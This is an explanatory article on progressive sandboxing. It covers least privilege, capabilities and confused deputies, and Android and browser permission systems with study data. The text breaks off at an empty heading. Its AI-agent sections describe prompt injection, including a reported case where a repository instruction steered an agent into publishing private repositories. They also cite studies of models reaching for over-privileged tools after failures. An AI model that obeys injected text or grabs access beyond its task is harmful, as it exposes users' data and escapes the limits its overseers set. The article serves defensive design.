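# Progressive sandboxing: starting software and AI agent tools with minimal access and expanding it on demand

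## How the pattern works and what it is meant to prevent

Progressive sandboxing starts a program with little access to the machine and accounts around it, and grants more only when its task requires it. A sandbox here is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and devices a program can reach. Phones, web browsers, desktop systems and online accounts have used forms of this pattern for years. Developers now also apply it to agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Similar approaches have other names, such as just-in-time elevation and elastic least privilege.

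### One task with two amounts of access

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a small web application. The agent works through tools, which are functions it can call to read a file or run a command, for example. It runs the test, reads the error, changes a few lines and runs the test again.

Without a sandbox, the agent's commands run under the developer's own account and can reach everything the developer can, though the task needs almost none of it. With progressive sandboxing, the agent starts with permission to read and write inside the project's folder and run the test command, but it has no network connection. This starting access is its baseline. The sandbox must also cover the test command, because the test runs whatever code the agent has just written.

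| What goes wrong | Reach with all of the developer's access | Reach with the minimal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake, such as a delete command aimed at the wrong folder | Every file the developer can delete, and any server or database whose keys lie on the disk | Files in the project's folder, including work that nobody has copied elsewhere |
| A hijacked agent, working for someone else | All of that, plus reading private keys and saved logins, sending them to any address, and publishing code in the developer's name | The project's code, which the agent could alter in the hope that the developer later runs it outside the sandbox |

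A program's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it holds. Starting with minimal access greatly reduces the blast radius but does not eliminate it. An agent can still write malicious code, and the sandbox cannot control what people do with that code afterwards.

Now suppose the test fails because a library is missing, and fetching the library requires network access. The agent makes an access request, which is a request for something outside the baseline, made while the program runs. A reviewer, which may be the developer, a fixed rule or another AI model, approves or denies it. An approval is called a grant, and every grant has a scope (here, the one address that hosts the library) and a lifetime (here, until the download ends). When the download ends, the agent returns to its baseline.

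Progressive sandboxing doesn't work if the limits exist only in the agent's instructions. From release 1.14, the code editor Zed sandboxes its agent's terminal commands and web fetches by default, and the operating system enforces the limits whether or not the agent follows instructions. Many agents have had weaker protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems, and found that such agents usually keep security guidance in text files that the model reads. Only the model applies that guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

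### Least privilege

The minimal baseline follows the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that when few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check if somebody misuses it.

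A second principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, explains why the agent starts with no access and gains it, instead of starting with access to everything except a list of forbidden items. If somebody forgets to allow a necessary address, the download fails and the developer notices within a minute, whereas leaving a dangerous address off a list of forbidden ones has no visible effect until an attacker uses it.

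In practice, software and accounts often have far more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. It also cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts and services used 1% of their permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that access which changes while a program runs is much harder to reason about than access fixed beforehand. In their example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could read file X means checking the file's current list of readers, then whether O'Hara can change that list, or change who may change it, and so on. The same applies to the agent with the failing test. Its blast radius at any moment depends on the access it holds, but it could eventually reach everything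 the reviewer would approve. If the reviewer approves every request, starting with minimal access only briefly delays the agent. This is a real danger with human reviewers, who pay less attention as similar requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The agent in the first version of the story could read the developer's private keys even though nobody had decided that it should. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has simply because of the user or account it runs as. MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* give Unix user accounts and browser cookies as examples. A browser automatically attaches a site's cookies to requests for that site, so each request has the user's access no matter who prompted it.

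The classic example of the harm is a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a protected file. To allow this, its operators gave it permission to write to the file's folder. A user then asked the compiler to put its ordinary output in the statistics file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it opened the file without checking whose right it was using. This is the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program acting for two parties uses one party's privileges to carry out the other's request. Extra checks can fix a single case, but programmers would need to add them almost everywhere the compiler opens a file.

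The alternative is capabilities, which date from work on shared computers in the mid-1960s. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that the system can accept as proof that its holder may access the object named on it. A running program holds a list of these tickets and can access only the objects they name. Each ticket is marked with the permitted actions, such as read only or read and write, and the list can grow and shrink as the program runs.

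Ordinary systems already contain something close to this. When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file and that the program cannot make up for itself. If the compiler had accepted only open descriptors from its users, the trick would have failed, because the user could not have opened the statistics file for writing. The equivalent for the coding agent is a handle to the project's folder instead of access to the developer's whole account. Granting the agent more access then means giving it another handle.

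### Prompt injection

Agents are also deputies, and they are unusually easy to confuse. Text in a web page, an error log or a comment in borrowed code can make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. This is prompt injection, the usual way attackers hijack agents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the models themselves. It describes them as "inherently confusable" because the underlying technology does not distinguish data from instructions, and defences that try to mark the difference are added on top of it afterwards.

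Designers also cannot simply forbid agents to revise their tasks in response to text they read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which pleases the user. Like a hijacked agent, it has revised its task because of text it found. The two cases differ in where the text came from and how far the task changed, and current agents are poor at judging where text came from.

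According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC therefore advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a fix, and to reconsider using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Progressive sandboxing is meant to reduce the impact, but it does not stop the agent from being fooled.

On GitHub, an agent can work through a token, a credential that carries its user's access. Parkinson and colleagues describe an older type of token with a broad repository scope. It gives an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository its user has access to. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two tools, both read-only. Researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs reported in 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could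 steer an agent with such excess access into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But that token would be useless if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

### Two patterns that differ from this one

The simplest approach is to grant all access at installation. The program lists everything it might ever use, as apps did on older versions of Android, and the user either accepts the whole list or goes without the program. The user has to decide before seeing the program do anything, and the program keeps its access even if it never uses it.

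With privilege dropping, by contrast, a program starts with broad access, does its setup, and then gives up what it no longer needs before it touches anything dangerous. This suits tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic, because it needs special access to open the network device and then interprets packets that an attacker may have written. According to MIT's notes, two lines of code were enough to confine it with Capsicum, a mechanism in the FreeBSD operating system. The program opens everything it needs and then enters a mode that neither it nor any process it starts can leave. Similarly, a program can tighten but never loosen the limits it sets with Linux's seccomp, which filters the calls it makes to the operating system, or with OpenBSD's pledge, which it uses to declare the kinds of operation it will still need.

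Once a program permanently gives up access, there is no reviewer for an attacker to fool or wear down. However, somebody must know at the start what the rest of the run will require, and programs that open files only when they first need them tend to break. For programs that must make new network connections from inside the sandbox, the notes suggest a helper that stays outside and opens connections for them according to a policy. This helper is effectively a reviewer. The two patterns combine well because the program can ask for access but can never widen its own boundary.

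### Why an agent's needs are hard to foresee

An ordinary app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can check that list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no developer who knows the task and no program to inspect, because the only specification is a sentence from the user. A browsing agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its working memory may now contain text written by strangers. Wiping that memory before working out the new permissions would be safe, but would also discard what the agent had learned.

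Even a single task usually starts with an incomplete plan. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that an agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results, and that different routes to the same goal need different access. For example, an assistant preparing a report could process the records on the user's machine or send them to an online service, and permission to read the records does not settle whether it may send them. This uncertainty tempts developers to expose a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) links that temptation to the same flexibility that makes agents useful.

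Computing permissions from the task description seems like a good way to choose an agent's baseline access, but not a good reason to do without access requests. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can compute the necessary permissions when it assigns a task, because the task arrives as machine-readable text. It rightly adds that no agent can misuse a credential that the system never issues. But "fix the failing test" does not mention a missing library, so no system could have computed the need for one from those words. Task descriptions can also be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may call for more access than the user intended.

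Some AI agents use more access than they need when the choice is left to them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, all able to do the job, but the narrow tools were made to fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Early switching became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The measure is strict, since it counts a switch as excessive even when only one narrow tool remains untried, and newer models may do better.

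Telling models more about their tools helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description, which reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most of the eight models, though, the information mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the model had tried the standard ones, so enforcement outside the model is still necessary.

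### Six questions to ask of any such system

Designs differ a good deal in how they carry the pattern out, and six questions bring the differences into view.

1. What is the baseline? If it is too small, routine work produces a stream of requests. If it is too large, the agent rarely has to ask, and the sandbox protects little.

2. What triggers an access request? The program may run into the boundary and fail, or it may ask before it tries. Sometimes the user's own action serves as the request.

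3. Who reviews it, and on what information? Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts that the access system itself holds, because an injected instruction can control the agent's own account of why it needs something.

4. What is the scope? It may be one file, one folder, one website or a whole account. Grants also add up. Private data, text from strangers and a channel to the outside are each manageable alone, but together they give an injected instruction what it needs to steal the data, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

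5. What is the lifetime? Ending a grant in the middle of a job can disrupt legitimate work, while letting the job finish may expose a file that its owner has just realised is sensitive. Some effects outlast the grant anyway: Zhou and Zhang give the example of a stored result that survives after the agent has lost access to its source.

6. What happens after a refusal? The agent might stop and report, find a narrower route, or ask again in different words. The models that Yang and colleagues tested met passing faults, not refusals, but an agent that treats both as obstacles will go looking for a more powerful tool, and a user tired of interruptions may switch the sandbox off.

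## Android: from permission lists at installation to requests at the moment of use

Until Android 6 in 2015, users had to accept or reject an app's whole list of permissions when installing it. On current versions, an app has to ask while it is running, and the user can grant a permission for one session or revoke it later. Researchers have studied how people behave under both systems, so Android is a good case for testing whether asking at the moment of use helps.

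### One location request from start to finish

Take a bus timetable app with a button that finds the nearest stop. The app starts in a sandbox without access to the phone's location. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* describes how it can get that access:

1. The developer declares the location permissions in the manifest, a file that comes with the app. One permission covers approximate location and another covers precise location. Android classes both as "dangerous", its word for permissions that protect private data or sensitive functions, so declaring them only allows the app to ask.
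2. The user taps the button. The app checks whether it already holds the permission and, if it doesn't, calls the system function that requests it. It may first show a screen of its own to explain why it wants the location.
3. Android draws the permission dialog. The developer cannot change it, so a dishonest app cannot pass off a location request as something else. The dialog names the access but gives no reason for it.
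4. The user chooses precise or approximate location, and then allows access while the app is in use, allows it only this time, or refuses.
5. Android passes the answer to the app and enforces it. The system checks for the permission whenever the app tries to read the location, so the app gains nothing by ignoring a refusal.

Google tells developers to keep the rest of the app working after a refusal and not to nag. The bus app could let the user type in a street name instead, and it may ask for the permission once more. If the user refuses a second time, Android stops showing the dialog for that permission while the app stays installed, and the user can reverse the decision only in the phone's settings. According to Android Developers, before Android 11 the dialog came back with every request until the user chose "don't ask again". The newer limit gives developers a reason of their own to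 time requests well, because a request that confuses the user wastes one of the app's two chances.

### How the grants became narrower

The first run-time grants were broad. An app that was given access to the user's location for one search kept that access indefinitely and could also use it in the background. Google has since narrowed these grants in stages.

| Android version | What changed |
|---|---|
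| 6 (2015) | Apps request sensitive permissions while they run |
| 10 (2019) | Reading the location in the background requires a separate permission |
| 11 (2020) | Users can grant location, camera or microphone "only this time", and apps lose their permissions after months without use |
| 12 (2021) | Users can give an approximate location to an app that asks for a precise one |
| 13 (2022) | A photo picker shares chosen pictures without any permission |
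| 17 (2026) | A location button and a contacts picker take the place of many broader requests, and apps need permission to reach other devices on the local network |

A one-time grant lasts while the app is on screen and for a short period after the user leaves it. If the app starts a task with a constant notification during that time, such as turn-by-turn directions, it keeps access to the location until the task stops. The separate background permission is for apps such as family trackers, which have to report a position even when they are not in use.

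Approximate location lets users limit what an app learns about where they are without refusing it access. Android used to place the phone in a grid square 2 km wide, which hides a person well in a city but poorly in open country, where only a handful of users may share the square. Clifford and Rulhania (2026) explain in *Redefining Location Privacy* that Android 17 uses a larger area in places where fewer people live.

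When an app requests a picture through the photo picker, the system shows the user's library in its own window and gives the app only the pictures the user selects. Desktop systems use the same idea for files. Android 17 extends this approach to the address book, and according to Android Authority's *Here's how Android 17 is keeping your contacts private*, the picker can limit both which contacts the app receives and which details of each. iOS let users restrict an app to selected photos before Android did, starting with iOS 14 in 2020, and Privacy Guides' *Android 17 Beta Introduces the Contact Picker and the Local Network Permission* (2026) notes that it also had a picker for individual contacts first.

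The location button goes further than a one-time grant, because the user's tap starts the request. The system draws the button inside the app, and the developer can change its colours and shape but must keep the location icon and choose the label from a fixed list. The first tap opens a permission dialog, and once the user agrees, later taps in the same session don't show it again. Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button* also describes an optional line in the manifest that stops the app from obtaining precise location in any other way, much as a program gives up access when it drops privileges.

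Google Play, the main Android app store, also reviews whether apps need the access they request. Under rules that Android Developers announced for January 27, 2027, apps built for Android 17 will have to use the location button for one-time or infrequent requests for precise location. Developers who want broader access must declare why neither the button nor an approximate location is enough. Lasting access to precise location must be essential to the app's main purpose or a major feature. A similar rule will require apps to use the contacts picker unless they need broad access to the address book.

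Some permissions are still very broad. An app allowed to change contacts can change all of them, although Schenck (2026) reports in *Android is locking down permissions to keep your contacts safe* that Google is starting to separate single edits from bulk ones.

### What people made of the installation screen

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that the installation page listed any. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one right option.

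Some of the confusion came from the page itself. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it let the app make calls. Repetition also made some people pay less attention. Three participants said they used to read the permissions but had stopped, and one woman no longer worried about location because so many apps requested it. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

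Current phones no longer have that page, so these percentages don't directly measure how people respond to today's dialogs. They are still evidence against showing a long list to someone who is busy with something else and has not yet seen what the app does.

### What apps did with the access they had

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied how apps used permissions after installation. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week and recorded every time an app tried to use something protected by a permission. They recorded 27 million attempts, more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% happened when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly while the screen was off.

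The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants these screenshots and asked whether they would have blocked the access. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 accesses, and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. In just over half of the cases they wanted to block, the access seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant said. Participants objected to 29% of the accesses by apps they were using and 43% of those by apps in the background.

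The phones in this study ran Android 4.1, which still had the installation page. The separate background permission has probably lowered the share of location use that nobody notices, and Android 17 shows an indicator whenever an ordinary app reads the location, so the 75% figure is out of date. The study's count of permission uses still matters for anyone designing access requests. Apps used the twelve sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour per person, too often for any system to ask about each use. One answer therefore has to cover many later uses, and Wijesekera and colleagues warned that an answer that suits the first use may not suit the rest.

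### How people answer at run time

The best evidence on the newer dialogs comes from *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions kept a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days. The app recorded 36,152 permission decisions on Android 6 to 10 and followed some of them with a short survey.

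People refused 16.7% of the time. They refused microphone requests most often, at 30%, compared with 15% for location and 12% for storage. Among the nine places the researchers compared, refusal rates ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina. Android 10 let users limit location access to times when the app was in use, and users chose this option for two thirds of the location grants on that version.

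The 16.7% and the 35% that people wanted to block in the earlier study measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that dialogs make people careless. Cao's participants answered real requests, usually from an app they had just opened, while Wijesekera's reviewed a sample of past accesses, many of them made in the background. Cao's participants had also responded to advertisements and agreed to install a monitoring app for $10, so they may be more relaxed about access than most people.

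### Does asking in context improve decisions?

Google advises developers to request a permission when the user starts to use the feature that needs it. This seems sensible, and Cao's data gives it some support. People refused 12.2% of the requests they expected and 26.9% of those they didn't, so they were using context to decide. But the requests were not randomly timed, and apps that ask at sensible moments may also be better in other ways.

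*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested the advice experimentally. The study used mock-ups of 30 apps, each in four versions that asked for a permission either at launch or in context, with or without a reason. Each of the 473 participants tried four apps, one for each combination, and said whether they would grant the permission. The estimated grant rate was 74% for requests at launch without a reason and 92% for requests in context with a reason.

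A higher grant rate is good for developers but is little evidence that people made good decisions, so the researchers also asked people to rate how informed they felt on a seven-point scale. Asking in context without giving a reason raised the rating by 0.30 points. Giving a reason at launch raised it by 0.66, and giving a reason in context raised it by 0.59, so asking in context brought no further benefit once the app gave a reason. Timing did not affect how much control people felt they had.

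Users can also feel informed when they have been misled, because a dishonest developer can time a request well and invent a plausible reason. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. Nobody in the experiment had real data at stake, and 37% of the participants thought that the operating system had written the reason, when it came from the app. The risk of confusion may be greater on iOS, which puts the developer's text inside the system's dialog. Elbitar and colleagues recommend a label that names the app as the author.

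Cao's figures on explanations leave out some refusals. The refusal rate was 7.1% for requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% for the others. But many apps put a "Not now" button on their explanation, and a user who taps it never reaches the system dialog, so the refusal is missing from the 7.1%. The researchers found 540 such refusals, alongside 1,804 explanations that did lead to a decision in the dialog. Counting these refusals would put the rate for explained requests at roughly 28%. This estimate is crude, since some of those people may have answered a later request, but it is enough to make the experiment the better evidence.

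These studies show that asking in context leads people to agree more often and helps them feel informed when nothing else explains the request, but not that people make better decisions. A stronger argument for asking late is that people who never tap the "nearest stop" button never have to decide, and the app never gets their location. Many developers pass up this benefit. In an automated check of popular apps, Elbitar and colleagues found that 70% of 2,569 requests came at launch, although their tool was more likely to find early requests than ones deep inside an app.

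### Grants that outlive their use

If somebody installs the bus app for a weekend in another city and lets it use their location while it is open, that permission has no end date, even if they forget about the app. Android 11 partly addressed this by resetting an app's sensitive permissions if nobody uses it for a few months. Google announced that phones with Android 6 or later would get the same protection from December 2021 (Android Developers Blog, 2021). It does not give the exact period, and a spokesperson told The Register (2021) that the company kept it vague so that nobody could game it. Newer versions of Android also stop an unused app's background work and notifications, according to Android Developers' *App hibernation*.

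Some apps are exempt, including those that an employer uses to manage the phone. Apps that work in the background arguably should be exempt too, such as a child-safety app that relies on location but may go unopened for months.

The larger gap is that the system tracks whether the app is used, not whether the permission is used. If someone checks the timetable in a bus app every morning, the app can keep location access for years after they used it once to find the nearest stop. People rarely revoke permissions by hand. In Cao's study, people made about 8% of their decisions in the settings menu, and 40% of those withdrew a permission, so 1,719 people made fewer than 1,200 withdrawals in a month. Since Android 13, an app can give up a permission it no longer needs, but only if its developer chooses to have it do so.

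In Cao's surveys, people said they would have preferred a temporary grant for 24% of the permissions they granted. Android added an "only this time" option soon afterwards, but only for location, camera and microphone. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which a machine-learning model detects when the circumstances of an access have changed and the system asks the user again only then. This would catch the bus app if it began reading the location in a new situation, provided the model detected the change.

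### Apps that refuse to work without access

Android lets users refuse a permission, but it cannot make an app useful afterwards. A developer can still close the app after a refusal, so users must accept that permission or go without the app, just as they once had to accept the whole list at installation. In *Permissions*, posted on a developers' forum, Valentino described an app that shows an error message and quits when the user denies a permission it needs. Users who had also chosen "don't ask again", an option meant to prevent repeated requests, could not run the app at all until they found the settings page where they could grant the permission.

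Valentino's app may well have needed the permission, but a torch app demanding the address book would behave the same way, and the user can't tell the two apart. In Cao's surveys, people gave "I think the app won't work otherwise" as a reason for 25% of their grants. Some of them were surely right, since a navigation app does need a location, but app developers also have a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

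One technical answer is to let the app run on false or empty data. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, an earlier research system, AppFence, did this and broke a third of the apps its designers tested. Approximate location and the pickers are less disruptive because they give the app real, usable data, only less of it. A weather app, for example, should still run with a location that is a few kilometres off.

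The Play rules on location and contacts are attractive mainly because the store can refuse to distribute an app to anyone, whereas a single user can only uninstall it. However, the rules depend on developers' own declarations, and they ban collecting location for advertising or analytics only when that is the sole purpose. A shopping app that also uses location for a store finder can declare that purpose and avoid the ban.

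## Web browsers: permission by site and the effort to ask less often

Websites request access to cameras, locations and notifications much as apps do, but nobody installs a website and no store reviews it first. A person may open dozens of unfamiliar sites in a day, and any of them can request access as soon as it loads. Browser makers therefore give every site very little access at first, and they have spent years trying to show people fewer requests. Google has published experiments on tens of millions of Chrome users, so browsers offer good evidence about the effects of asking less often.

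### From a page's call to a stored decision

A browser keeps separate permissions for each origin, which is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a page's address. Chrome for Developers' *One-time permissions in Chrome* compares each origin to a separate app. By default, a page can run code, store data under its own origin and exchange data with its server, but it can't read open pages from other origins, look through files on the disk, or use the camera, microphone or location.

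Suppose someone joins a call on a video-meeting site for the first time:

1. The page's code calls a browser function that asks for the camera.
2. The browser looks for a decision it has already stored for this origin. If the user allowed the camera on an earlier visit, the video starts at once. If the user blocked it, the page gets an error and the user sees no prompt.
3. If there is no stored decision, the browser shows a prompt that names the site and the device. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, shows one prompt at a time and keeps the others in a queue.
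4. The user answers. Google's *Change site settings permissions* lists three choices: "Allow this time", "Allow while visiting the site" and "Never allow". The user can also close the prompt or, on a desktop computer, ignore it.
5. Chrome stores the second and third answers and applies them on every later visit. If the user closed or ignored the prompt, the site can ask again.

A notification request takes the same route, but a grant lets the site send messages even when it isn't open.

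A lasting grant can cover more than the user had in mind. Browsers don't require a click before a page turns on the camera, because that would break older sites. Mozilla's *One-time permissions are here to stay!* (2025) points out that an open tab with permission could therefore start recording at any time. The grant also extends to other companies' code on the page, so advertising scripts can use a permission that the user meant only for the site (Karlin, *Intent to Prototype*, 2026). Google planned to restrict those scripts starting with Chrome 146, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, a notice that its developers post before releasing a feature.

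### How people answered notification requests

Most of the unwanted requests were for notifications. In *"Shhh...be quiet!"*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 800 million notification prompts that over 300 million Chrome users saw on about 70,000 websites. Notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts. People granted 10% of the notification requests on desktop and 21% on Android phones.

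The other answers depended heavily on the design of the prompt. On desktop computers, people could keep reading with the prompt open, and the average user closed 37% of prompts, ignored 36% and blocked 15%. On Android, the prompt covered the page until the user responded, and the average user blocked 54%. Some people probably chose to block just to get to the page, but Chrome stores that choice permanently.

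Firefox users accepted even fewer notification prompts. In one month of Firefox 63, they saw 1.45 billion prompts and accepted 23.66 million, or about one in sixty, according to Mozilla figures reported by CDRinfo. In about 500 million cases they clicked "Not Now", which allowed the site to ask again.

### Making the prompt quieter

Google first responded with a prompt that people could easily ignore. Chrome showed a crossed-out bell in the address bar on desktop computers, and on Android it showed a small bar with a message that it had blocked notifications. Users could click through to allow them.

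When Google showed this design to everyone in a test group, grants fell by 79% with the desktop version it eventually chose and by 89% with the Android version. According to minutes from a meeting of the W3C (2023), which sets web standards, Chrome also tried replacing the full prompt with a small "Share location?" label in the address bar. Grant rates dropped from 20% to below 1%, and Chrome did not release that design. Moving the question to a label can't have changed people's minds about sharing their location, so many of the lost grants must have come from users who would have agreed if they had noticed the question.

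Chrome therefore showed the quiet prompt only to users who had blocked three notification requests in a row within 28 days, and on a list of sites whose requests people blocked unusually often. On the listed sites, 30% of users still saw the ordinary prompt so that Google could tell when a site had improved and take it off the list. Bilogrevic and colleagues compared two groups, totaling more than 40 million users, over ten days. The table gives the average rates per user.

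| Answer to notification requests | Desktop, ordinary prompt only | Desktop, with quiet prompts | Android, ordinary prompt only | Android, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Blocked | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

This is a large gain on Android, because many people who would have had to block a request could now ignore it. The loss to websites was somewhat larger than the paper's summary suggests. The summary puts the effect on grants at less than 5%, but the average grant rate per website on Android fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of about 9%.

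These rules affected few requests. The listed sites produced only 1% of notification prompts on Android and 3% on desktop computers. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a small machine-learning model that runs on the user's computer and replaces the rule about three blocks in a row. It predicts whether the user will grant a request from past answers, the type of permission, and whether the user clicked or typed shortly before. Chrome uses it only for people who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in 28 days. In June 2023 it handled 43% of notification requests on desktop computers and quieted 96% of those, and it handled 24% of location requests and quieted 81% of those.

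Users granted only 1% of the requests that the model had quieted, which the paper reports as 99% precision. This figure overstates the model's accuracy because a request that someone would have granted but never noticed counts as a correct prediction. In the paper's survey, 51% of people had not noticed the quiet prompt, and a quarter of respondents said they were very or extremely likely to allow the access the site had requested. The researchers suggest that people's stated intentions differ from their behaviour, which is plausible, but the sharp drop in grants during the earlier tests suggests that visibility matters too.

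Still, 84% of the respondents who were asked called the quieting at least moderately helpful, while 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Only 40% picked a useful first step for overriding it. The survey drew 13,109 usable responses, but just 1.3% of the people invited took part, so the figures may not represent Chrome users in general.

Google still uses this approach. Its September 2025 article *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* said that Chrome considers users' preferences and the site's quality when deciding how prominently to show a request. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) announced that, from Chrome 155, notification prompts would no longer block the page and would disappear if the user did nothing. Microsoft took a simpler approach in 2020, making the quiet notification prompt the default for every site in Edge.

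### Requiring a click first

Mozilla chose a fixed rule that, since Firefox 72, has let a site ask to send notifications only after the user taps, clicks or presses a key. The site must ask within five seconds of that action, according to Harbach (2024). Apple introduced a similar rule in Safari. Mozilla's rule was a major change for websites. A developer commented in Mozilla's *Require user gestures for push notifications* that under 1% of sites on the Firefox test version already asked after such an action.

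A fixed rule is easy for developers to understand and treats every user alike. But a click is weak evidence that somebody wants notifications. If any click on the page counts, a site can ask when the user closes a cookie notice or opens a menu. Chrome's model uses a recent click as one signal among several. This avoids relying too much on the click, but developers can't predict as easily what users will see.

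Google has also tested a stricter rule that silences notification and location requests when the user hasn't interacted with the page. Venkat (2026), in *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups*, found it in January 2026 as an experimental setting in Canary, the version Google uses for early tests.

### Stopping after three dismissals

Sites could once repeat a permission request without limit if the user closed the prompt without choosing. Since Chrome 59 in 2017, a third dismissal blocks the site from requesting that permission for a week. The site may then ask again, but another dismissal restores the block. Ng (2017), in *Intent to Implement And Ship*, justified the number with data from Chrome users. Over 95% of the prompts that people eventually allowed or blocked had fewer than three earlier dismissals, while more than a quarter of the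 prompts they dismissed had three or more. The limit could therefore remove many prompts while preventing few decisions.

The rule was still in force in January 2026. Like Android's limit of two refusals, it gives developers a reason to wait for a good moment to ask. It can also leave users who have changed their minds unable to accept the page's next request, which fails without a visible prompt.

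### Ending grants sooner

Chrome 116, released in 2023, added an "Allow this time" option for location, camera and microphone on desktop computers, three years after Android introduced one-time grants. The permission ends when the user closes or leaves the page, when the page has been in the background for five minutes, or after 16 hours at most. The five-minute timer doesn't run while a page is using the camera or microphone, so a user can switch tabs during a meeting without cutting off the call.

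Chrome for Developers attributes the change to user research, which found that people often weren't ready to make a lasting decision about a site. According to the announcement, which gives no grant rates, the option might make people more willing to try a feature but less willing to grant permanent access. A website can't tell whether its grant is permanent, because the browser reports both kinds as "granted". This is sensible, since otherwise a site could refuse to work until the user granted permanent access.

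Firefox and Safari rely more on temporary access. Firefox grants one-time access to the camera and microphone by default and lets users tick a box to keep it, while Safari offers only one-time access. One-time access means more prompts for someone who joins meetings every day, but it prevents a site from using an old grant to turn on the camera months later. According to Mozilla, some sites used to treat users without lasting permission as newcomers at every meeting, and some didn't work for them at all.

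Chrome removes lasting permissions, such as camera and location access, from sites the user hasn't visited recently. Google extended this to notifications in October 2025 (Android Authority, *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications*, 2025). Chrome removes a site's notification permission only if the user rarely engages with the site and the site sends many notifications. It tells the user what it has removed, and the user can restore it. Agarwal, in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*, says that people interact with fewer than 1% of notifications, and that in tests the removals barely changed the total number of clicks. So people lost very few notifications they would have used. Chrome's notification rule is a closer test of whether a permission is still useful than Android's reset, which depends on whether the app is used.

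By August 2026 Chrome also revoked permission from networks of abusive sites, and Google's servers limited how many messages disruptive sites could send. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) report in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* that the year's work cut notifications to Android users by over 7 billion a day, but they don't say how much each measure contributed.

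### Putting the request inside the page

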